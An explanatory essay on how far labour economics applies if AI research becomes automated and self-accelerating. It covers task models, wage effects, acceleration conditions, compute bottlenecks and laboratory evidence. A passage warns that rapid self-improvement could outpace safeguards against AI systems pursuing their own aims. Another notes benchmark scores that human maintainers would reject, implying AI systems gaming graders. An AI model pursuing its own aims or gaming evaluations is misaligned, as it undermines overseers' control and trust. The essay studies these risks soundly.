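# How far labour-market analysis still applies if AI becomes rapidly self-improving

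## What does labour-market analysis assume, and what would self-improving AI change?

Labour economics studies who works, at what, and for how much. Economists who study artificial intelligence mostly use its tools. They break jobs into tasks, ask which tasks a machine could do more cheaply, and work out what follows for employment and wages. Economists developed this method while studying machines that improved over decades, such as looms, electric motors and computers. AI may differ because its developers use it to help build its successors. If that feedback became strong enough, AI could go from doing some office tasks to doing nearly all human work within a few years. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and about how much of the standard analysis would still apply if it did.

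The historical record supports economists' usual optimism about automation. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* acknowledges that over two centuries of automation, average wages rose, living standards improved, and the permanent mass unemployment that many people feared never came. It then argues that this pattern may break. To judge whether the record tells us anything about self-improving AI, we need to know why economists think automation had these results.

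### Tasks, pay and shares

In a task model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever costs less. A job is a bundle of tasks, so machines can take over part of it. The task model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) places all tasks on a line from 0 to 1, with machines doing those on one side of a dividing point and people doing the rest. Automation moves the point so that machines do more of the tasks, and if it reaches the end of the line, people have none left.

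Pay in such a model follows the *marginal product*, the extra output from one more unit of an input. In a competitive market, a firm keeps hiring until the last worker adds only as much as he or she costs. Machines also earn their marginal product, which goes to their owners. The marginal product of labour is different from average output per worker, and the two can move in opposite directions. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to oversee them. Output per employee rises a lot, but labour's marginal product is now what a second overseer would add, which is little.

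The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of machines, land and firms. The average wage is the labour share times total output, divided by the number of workers. It can therefore rise even as the labour share falls, if output per worker grows enough.

The debate also relies on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two things when their relative price changes by one per cent. The elasticity is very high between two brands of petrol and low between aircraft and pilots. When it is below one, each input is essential, and if one becomes scarce relative to the other, its share of spending grows. Economists apply the idea both within tasks and between them, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A machine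 might be a perfect substitute for a person within a task, such as reading X-rays, while the tasks themselves remain poor substitutes for each other, because no number of X-ray readings can replace a missing surgeon.

### Why a machine can raise or lower the wage

Automation reduces demand for workers by shifting tasks from people to machines, which is called the displacement effect. It also has an opposing productivity effect, because cheaper production expands output and so increases demand for workers in the tasks that remain.

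In a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and ten tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, so each task always gets a tenth of all spending. People do five of the tasks and machines do the other five, so workers receive half of all income. If daily output is 10,000, the daily wage is 50. If an invention then lets the existing machines do a sixth task, the workers who used to do it move to the remaining four, and the labour share falls to 40 per cent. Output would have to rise by a quarter, to 12,500, for the wage to stay at 50.

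Whether the wage rises or falls depends on how capable the machines are. Let K be the number of workers that all the machines together could stand in for. Output is proportional to the geometric mean of the ten task quantities, so the invention multiplies it by [25⁴ × (K/6)⁶ ÷ (20⁵ × (K/5)⁵)]^(1/10). With K at 200, output rises by about 5 per cent and the wage falls to 42. With K at 3,000, output rises by about 38 per cent and the wage rises to about 55. The labour share is 40 per cent in both cases.

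The low-wage result depends on a fixed stock of machines. If firms could buy as many as they liked at an unchanged price, and all workers were interchangeable, the wage would rise in both cases, because production has become cheaper, each machine earns what it earned before, and competition passes the saving on to labour. But real workers are not interchangeable. Tawil recounts that after the mechanised loom spread in the early nineteenth century, wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply and many thousands of artisans lost their livelihood. A higher average wage elsewhere did little to help them.

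*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same split for AI, in which the change in the wage equals the productivity effect minus the displacement effect. When AI and labour are perfect substitutes, the displacement effect is larger and the wage falls. When they are complements, so that more of one makes the other more valuable, the wage rises even as income shifts towards capital.

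In the account so far, the labour share can only fall. The creation of new tasks, in which people have an advantage over machines, pushes it back up. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect and show that in their model it always raises both the labour share and the demand for labour. The effect is substantial. By Tawil's figures, 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. He also cites a study in which Finnish firms that adopted automation technologies between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent, because they used the technologies to make new products rather than to cut staff.

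The model does not guarantee that new tasks will appear fast enough to offset those lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in industry data that employment had grown more slowly over the preceding three decades because displacement had accelerated, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened. The balance between displacement and reinstatement that held for most of the twentieth century had already begun to shift before AI chatbots were widely used.

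### The reassurance, and what it takes for granted

Economists who want to calm fears about automation often start with the *lump-of-labour fallacy*, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work a machine takes is gone. Cheaper production leaves people with more money, which they spend on things that someone has to make. Calum Chace, a writer on AI, accepts this in Forbes (2025) but isn't reassured, because nothing guarantees that humans will do the new work. His example is the horse. The United States had 22 million working horses in 1915 and has about two million horses now, although Americans still want transport. But he makes a large concession to the economists, which is that almost everyone can have a job as long as there are *some* paid jobs that machines cannot do.

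Labour-market analysis also uses *comparative advantage*, an idea that David Ricardo developed for trade between countries. It implies that a task should go to whoever gives up less by doing it, even if someone else does it better. Suppose a computer can read 1,000 scans or give ten careful consultations in an hour, while a radiologist can read ten scans or give five consultations. The computer is better at both, but each consultation it gives leaves 100 scans unread, compared with two for the radiologist. So the radiologist should talk to patients. Econlib, an economics site, uses a similar case to argue that AI can strengthen the human advantage in judgement. It adds that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from the trade, but not how they divide the gains. A person can therefore have a comparative advantage in something and still earn very little from it.

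I count four assumptions behind the reassurance.

- Some tasks remain that only people can do, or that people do more cheaply. Displaced workers need somewhere to go.
- People have time to go there. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, shows how much can hang on this. By default its workers move seamlessly from automated tasks to the others, which relieves shortages there and lets output grow. Its builders also allow for incomplete movement, and then the tasks that machines can't do hold back the whole economy more tightly.
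- Machines are tools with owners. A loom doesn't bargain for its earnings or resist when someone switches it off.
- Law and property stay in place. Employers honour contracts, governments collect taxes, and people who own shares in a machine keep what it earns.

Even with all four in place, the reassurance is only partial. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, points out in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the winners from a new technology may never compensate the losers, and that standard theory allows for lower wages in the new equilibrium if the owners of firms and capital claim a larger share of income.

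### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

These three terms refer to different things, though people often use them as if they named a single event. Which of the four assumptions is in doubt depends on which term applies.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do, given enough compute (computing capacity and the energy to run it). *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a similar definition, treating AGI as a method for turning compute into any kind of useful work. Restrepo includes physical work, done by computer-controlled machinery, and even therapy, where he supposes that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He also stresses that AGI won't necessarily do all the work it can. If compute is scarce, an economy with AGI may leave some tasks to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

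AI researchers often use "AGI" to mean something weaker. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. An economy with such a system could still need good surgeons and plumbers. An economist and an engineer who both expect "AGI by 2030" may therefore be predicting quite different labour markets.

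*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. To qualify, according to Genewein and colleagues, a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and it should take perhaps a tenth of the time.

*Recursive self-improvement* names a process rather than a level of ability, and people use the term inconsistently. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared its uses in a short research note. Everyone agrees that the term refers to feedback from the capabilities of AI models to the improvement of AI models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that the growth rate itself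 keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for AI that designs its own successor with full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that Clark used two versions in the same month, a "maximalist" one, which is the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds.

The older picture of self-improving AI as a single program rewriting its own code adds to the confusion. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rejects it as a definition because the feedback can equally run through a combination of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* uses "hard" for the self-rewriting program and "easy" for the case where AI becomes good enough at research to replace the people who develop AI. The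 easy version should be familiar to labour economists because it is the automation of an occupation, though automating this one would have unusually large consequences for every other occupation.

It seems to me most useful to define recursive self-improvement broadly, as feedback in which more capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable, whatever the strength of that feedback. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for the case where AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. By their rough estimate, the feedback is not yet that strong, though it seems to be strengthening. They also correct the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would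 "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, because progress could slow even after machines took over all AI research if each improvement were harder to find than the last.

Each of the three could arrive without the others. Restrepo models an economy with AGI in which compute grows for reasons outside the model, so AI need not contribute to its own development. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with larger scale, new technical paradigms and large collectives of AI systems. Acceleration could also come well before AGI. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely at first in "narrow" capabilities, in fields such as software and mathematics where a computer can check answers quickly, while progress in messier domains lags.

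### What breaks, and what breaks it

AGI breaks the assumption that there will always be tasks only people can do, even if it takes a century to arrive. The argument against the lump-of-labour fallacy still implies that there will be more work, but not that humans will do it, because machines can also do any new task that people invent. The weaker claim that people will do some tasks because compute has better uses still holds, but it doesn't establish that they could live on the pay.

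But the other assumptions would mostly still hold if AGI arrived slowly. Older workers could retire from disappearing occupations, and younger ones could avoid them. Parliaments would have decades to change the tax system. In Restrepo's model, markets stay competitive and the owners of compute receive the income from it, so ownership and law continue as before.

Labour-market analysis assumes that workers have time to move to new jobs, and rapid self-improvement takes that time away. Cunningham and colleagues say that speed distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration from AI progress in general, since it could compress generations of progress into a short period. They suspect that the costs of transition rise with the speed of change, as some economists argue happened when Chinese imports hit manufacturing towns. Suppose that retraining for an occupation takes two years, and that AI reaches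 any given new occupation within one. Retraining then fails even if there are always some jobs that only people can do, because the job is gone by the time the worker is ready. Something like this has happened in a milder form. Tawil cites research on a large American retraining programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. So an acceleration confined to narrow capabilities could break this assumption for programmers or analysts while the rest of the economy still had plenty of human work.

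A serious objection to this is that progress in a laboratory isn't the same as progress in an office. Tawil describes a camp of "patient" researchers who expect AI to spread over several decades whatever the models can do, because firms have to reorganise around it, sort out liability and check its work for mistakes; factories took more than forty years to make full use of electricity. Cunningham and colleagues also note that AI might be able to replace researchers at equal cost and still not do so, because of slow diffusion or regulation. I find this objection persuasive for the first years of an acceleration but weaker later on, because a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising and checking, and new firms built around AI wouldn't have to reorganise at all.

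The remaining assumptions concern ownership and law. Neither AGI nor rapid self-improvement breaks them by definition, but rapid self-improvement puts them under strain. Cunningham and colleagues warn that courts, regulators and democratic procedures might not keep up, that political elites might use a temporary jump in their power to capture institutions, and that small technical leads between firms or countries could become very large. Developers would also have less time to put safeguards in place against AI systems that pursue their own aims, and such systems are no longer tools in the sense the economic analysis requires.

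### Three ways in which the analysis could apply

People who argue over whether labour-market analysis "still applies" can mean at least three things by the phrase, and much of their disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

People who say labour-market analysis still applies may mean that its theory still holds. Restrepo is the clearest example. He uses a standard kind of labour-economics model, in which tasks are done by workers or compute and each earns its marginal product, and finds that labour's share of income tends towards zero. A forecast that work will lose its economic importance can therefore come from labour economics itself. The theory would fail if markets stopped being competitive, or if force rather than property decided who gets what.

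Economists who say labour-market analysis still applies may mean that wages and jobs are still the outcomes that matter most. Most people now get their share of what the economy produces by working, so employment and wages are a reasonable measure of how people are doing. If the labour share is 60 per cent, a 10 per cent rise in every wage shifts 6 per cent of national income to workers, holding the total fixed. If the labour share is 5 per cent, the same rise shifts only half of one per cent, and who owns the machines matters far more. Myerson argues that evaluating a technology already requires asking how it changes the distribution of wealth and power, as well as which jobs it destroys. The economists' best reply is that a family with no shares and no government transfers still depends on its wage, however little of national income goes to wages.

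Labour-market analysis may also assume that measurements arrive in time to be useful. The American government mainly tracks the spread of AI through a Census Bureau survey. According to Tawil, it asks firms a yes-or-no question about whether they use AI, but not how or how much they use it. That would be enough for a technology that takes forty years to spread. Employment figures lag further because they change only after firms have adopted a system and changed whom they hire, so an acceleration inside AI companies could be well under way before it affected those figures.

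## When would AI research that is done by AI keep accelerating?

AI progress would keep accelerating only if the extra research that better AI does outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. Let R be research effort, and suppose that the growth rate of A is proportional to

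R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much growth rises with research effort. If λ is one, doubling the effort doubles growth. If it is lower, growth less than doubles because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

As long as people do the research, R does not depend on A. With a fixed team and β at 0.5, each doubling of A takes 41 per cent longer than the last, and a company can keep growth steady only by hiring more researchers. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

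If AI does the research, and software twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then R rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

If β stays at 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 93 per cent, of the time of the last one. The times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 times the length of the first. No real software can double infinitely often, so this result means only that the formula must fail before that period ends. If λ is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last, and the total time has no limit.

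The time needed for the first thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) differs by only about a factor of two between the cases. If the first doubling takes a year, it takes about seven and a half years in the accelerating case and about fourteen in the slowing one. A one-off jump in speed could matter more than either exponent. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster on the day it arrives, and λ is only 0.4. Progress slows from then on, but the thousandfold improvement still takes only about 17 months, which would be far too little time for most workers to retrain.

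*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, higher baseline productivity speeds up progress but does not change whether the feedback amplifies itself. AI development could also pass the threshold for self-amplifying feedback before anyone saw an acceleration.

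### Software, chip designs and chip factories

AI could improve hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better training methods and makes better use of existing chips. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the design and research work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips.

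Forethought describes each loop with a number r, which is how many times output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In the notation above, r is λ divided by β, so it is 1.2 in the first worked example and 0.8 in the second. Progress accelerates if r is above one.

The historical estimates for software fall on both sides of that threshold, from 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming to 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. These figures count only savings in computing. Better software also produces more capable AI, which raises the estimate, while the limited supply of chips for experiments lowers it. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 after both adjustments, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chip technology, the note estimates about 4, then lowers this somewhat because chips are nearing physical limits. For chip production, it argues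 that r must be at least about one, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in robot design raises r further.

| Loops that AI has fully automated | Forethought's odds of acceleration |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | about 75% |
| All three together | about 90% |

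These odds are judgements, and they assume no regulation or other human obstacle. The range for software is 0.4 to 3.6, so the data do not settle the matter, and the odds of 50 per cent reflect that. The ordering of the loops is more informative than the odds, but the stronger loops are also slower and easier to see. Robots building chip factories would show up in investment and employment figures, while the software loop could run inside existing data centres.

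### Loops that feed each other

A loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own can still do so if another loop helps it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this for a whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They start from semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from research but ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs a growing research effort. They add an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers.

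Automation then strengthens two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances in one research sector help research in the others. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. If the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising.

The exact condition for explosive growth uses a table with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage increase in one sector's annual additions to its technology when its own or another sector's technology improves by one per cent. Growth is explosive when the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above one. Suppose a one per cent improvement in either of two sectors raises that sector's own annual additions by 0.8 per cent. On its own, each sector's growth would slow. If the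 improvement also raises the other sector's additions by 0.3 per cent, the eigenvalue is 1.1 and growth accelerates in both. If it raises them by only 0.1 per cent, the eigenvalue is 0.9 and growth slows in both.

This helps to explain the paper's most striking result. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity (the point at which its growth becomes infinite) within six years. Even a small contribution from other sectors can be decisive when software research is already close to the threshold.

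The six-year figure depends on several assumptions. The simulation begins with software research fully automated, so it gives no evidence that full automation will happen. The calibration extends trends from years when people did most of the research and the supply of chips was growing fast. The extra output has to go into research and equipment, which governments could prevent or investors could refuse to fund. The combined feedback also has to stay above the threshold for all six years. If it starts strong and then weakens, there would be a burst of growth but no singularity.

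The paper does consider bottlenecks, and finds that they do not overturn the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Much of the disagreement is about whether that condition holds. Someone who expects the last few research tasks to take decades to automate can accept all of the mathematics and still reject the forecast.

The economic loop can also run within a single AI company, without a boom in the wider economy. The company sells a better model and spends the revenue on chips and data for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already, though investors still fund most of AI companies' spending. Faster AI progress may not raise output as a whole, however, because slow-moving tasks elsewhere in the economy could hold it back.

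### How strong is the feedback now?

The simulation assumes full automation, which has not happened. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the feedback is today, and they express its strength as the product of three numbers.

The return to research (the same ratio as r) is the percentage by which software efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year, which means that efficiency has roughly tripled. The laboratories' staff and computing capacity have also roughly tripled each year, so the estimated return is one.

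The response of capability to software efficiency is the best measured of the three. Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. Across past models, each doubling of efficiency goes with a gain of about 4.5 points.

The least certain number is how much a more capable model adds to research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on it, so the paper calculates the threshold above which acceleration would sustain itself, which is about 15 per cent for each extra point of capability. At that rate, 4.5 extra points double the effective research effort. If the return to research effort is one, this is just enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency as quickly as the last.

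They then make a rough guess at the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Staff at Anthropic have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

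The fourfold figure is probably too high, for reasons given below, and it covers only the work that staff do, although research also depends on chips. Both points make the true feedback weaker than 9 per cent. But the threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and everything else is unchanged, the return to research is about two and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so feedback of 9 per cent would already exceed it. The 9 per cent is also an average over the period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that a point of capability now adds more than it did at first.

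So the finding that the loops are not yet strong enough is a best guess, and changing one disputed input could reverse it. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They know of many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but they do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

Forecasters disagree about how likely an acceleration is. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is a different event, which could happen without the growth of effective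 compute tripling.

### Would scarce chips stop the loop?

Economists and AI researchers have argued most over the objection that the need to run experiments would limit the acceleration. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, which uses chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million automated researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

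Whether research keeps accelerating depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. Suppose that, in the accelerating example where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, thinking contributes two-thirds of research effort, experiments contribute one-third, and the elasticity is exactly one. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the thinking no longer doubles research effort. λ in effect falls to 0.4, which is below β, so research slows instead of accelerating. With an elasticity below one, the supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, however many AI researchers there are. With an elasticity above one, enough thinking can replace experiments, and research keeps accelerating.

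Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and researchers between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Salaries did not take a growing share of the budget, which should have happened if firms needed chips and researchers in fixed proportions. The resulting estimate is about 2.6, which makes the two good substitutes.

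But models also grew enormously over those years, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. So Whitfill and Wu also measured firms' chips by how many experiments they could run on models close in size to the largest. By this measure, experiments became more expensive but firms still spent more on them, which gives an elasticity of about zero. That would make thinking and experiments almost perfect complements, and a software-only acceleration would stall.

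The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, since they care about results that hold for the next large model. But the evidence for it is thin. It comes from four firms, some of the salaries and headcounts are guesses, and the share of compute used for research is extrapolated from one firm in one year. It also describes human researchers, who may be worse than a future AI at choosing which experiments to run.

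A related worry is that better algorithms may be of limited use until someone builds the chips to exploit them. Hans Gundlach and others found that much algorithmic progress helps mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If the stock of chips were fixed, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work on small runs, as university laboratories do now.

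In practice, the supply of chips also grows. World AI computing capacity has been increasing about 3.3-fold a year, so an automated laboratory would have more computing power each year, even if software improvements alone were too weak to keep research accelerating. That growth could slow for lack of electricity or capital, or because of public opposition. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

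Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to investigate this is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling the staff alone would add almost nothing, compute is the bottleneck.

### Do agents only find the easy improvements?

Even with plenty of chips, automated researchers might run out of improvements they can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Each new agent makes a burst of improvements that people had missed, then stops, and people are still needed to find the rest. Each generation of AI therefore brings a single jump in progress, whereas in the usual models of AI R&D, better AI makes progress permanently faster.

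Cunningham and Shetty take some of their evidence from a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. Contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, and only four of those records, all recent, credit AI systems. Muon, a training method that people devised for the contest, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Two of the AI contributions saved around one per cent each, by replacing slow code with faster library calls and by merging two operations on the chip. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution in March 2026 was worth between a week and a month of professional work, though running the agent twice does not double that value.

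A later METR experiment on the same contest suggests the same conclusion. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 of labour for each one per cent increase in speed. An agent gets its first gains for much less, but its progress levels off after a few thousand dollars.

Cunningham and Shetty do not take this as proof against self-sustaining acceleration. Each new model can find improvements that earlier models could not, and whether acceleration continues depends on how many of these there are. In their terms, the process sustains itself if a doubling in the length of tasks an agent can do lets it improve the next generation by more than one further doubling. Nobody knows whether this condition holds. Their evidence dates from the spring of 2026, and their argument concerns what *successive* models can do, so it needs frequent rechecking.

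### Would skill at AI research carry over to other work?

The most important objection for workers may be that an AI could become very good at AI research and remain mediocre at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work the material to practise on does not exist. Code is text, so programmers left a record of the work itself. For negotiating a deal or running a company, the internet holds mostly commentary and advice, and Reed compares training on that to teaching a machine chess from commentary instead of games.

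Even if better AI could learn from far less data, Reed argues, that would not help where no relevant data exist. He also doubts that a laboratory could simulate what is missing, because its automated researchers could not check whether the simulation was right, and because some information, such as what customers will pay for, exists only once people make choices in a market. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that a sealed-off laboratory would mistake higher benchmark scores for general ability. He points out that the human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the benchmark solutions that automated graders accept.

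Reed's case is strongest for work that depends on local knowledge and other people's reactions. It is weaker against a system that learns quickly on the job, as a capable new employee does. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a narrow AI system doing AI research might, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discover a method for learning this way during use. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Reed doubts that anyone could perfect such a method without varied real problems to test it on. But a laboratory already has some varied problems, and the method would only need to work well enough for a system to start learning outside the laboratory.

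Data could also limit AI research. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering the text that models learn from, can be made only once. But AI systems may be able to produce other kinds of better data, such as practice problems with checkable answers, which would make data another part of the feedback loop that AI can improve.

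If Reed is right, AI companies would have to improve their systems one field after another, by putting them to work in hospitals, factories and law firms. Workers would still lose jobs, but labour-market data would be more likely to show the losses in time than if superintelligence arrived suddenly.

### What the laboratories report

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is already done by AI comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detail and includes some warnings about its own numbers.

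| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts lines, and by Anthropic's account almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Researchers' estimates of their own output with AI | Median of about four times, from 130 staff in March 2026 | Self-reported, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower |
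| Speeding up code that trains a small model | About 3-fold in May 2025, about 52-fold in April 2026 | People set the goal and the score in advance |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Better than the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Uses only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The 52-fold figure conflicts less with the apple-picking account than it seems to. A skilled person can make the same starting code four times faster in four to eight hours, so the code clearly had many easy improvements left. In the public GPT-2 contest, where people had been competing for nearly two years, AI found far less to improve.

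To test how well Claude chooses the next step, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the human choice had turned out badly and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. Newer models did better than older ones on these hard cases, but the results do not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment is good evidence that AI can run a whole project once someone has defined success.

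Staff surveys deserve the least trust. METR (2026) reviewed the argument about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Its own survey of technical workers produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's estimate of four times. METR also faulted Anthropic for overlooking that AI research could speed up a great deal before AI had automated all of it.

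OpenAI has published less evidence on the strength of the feedback. According to Willison (2026), a blog on software and AI, the company's account of its research shows that its use of coding agents rose sharply this year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at one per cent or less. The growth shows that OpenAI finds the agents worth the compute, but the share measures an input to research and doesn't show how output has changed.

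A laboratory can automate most of its coding without going much faster, because the remaining steps take up the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the new constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much of the code. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. This is consistent with AI doing much more of the work while people, chips or both still limit the speed. There could still have been a smaller acceleration, and a feedback loop that had only just passed the threshold would be hard to see in the totals.

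Outsiders could better judge whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating if the laboratories published how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these.

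## Would faster AI progress make the whole economy grow faster?

AI research could accelerate without making the economy grow much faster. Income per person in the United States has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electric light, engines, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during that time without changing the long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Perhaps these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

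Jones thinks AI may well raise the growth rate, but gradually, because weak links limit total output. Weak links are essential tasks that improve slowly. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

### What is unlimited output of some tasks worth?

Suppose AI could do some of the economy's tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one or more, total output becomes unlimited too, because people can use the free tasks in place of the others. If it is below one, the remaining tasks hold output down. The formula is simplest at 0.5, where total output Y satisfies

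1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + … + aₙ/Yₙ

Here Y₁ is the quantity of task 1 and a₁ is its importance, and likewise for the other tasks. The formula works like the time needed to make a product in stages, where 1/Y is the total time and each term is the time for one stage. In a competitive market, a task's share of this sum is also its share of costs. If AI makes tasks with a combined cost share s unlimited, their terms fall to zero and only 1−s of the sum remains, so output is multiplied by 1/(1−s). Computer scientists use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it runs faster.

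For any other elasticity σ below one, the multiplier is 1/(1−s) raised to the power σ/(1−σ).

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Output multiplied by, at elasticity 0.3 | At elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
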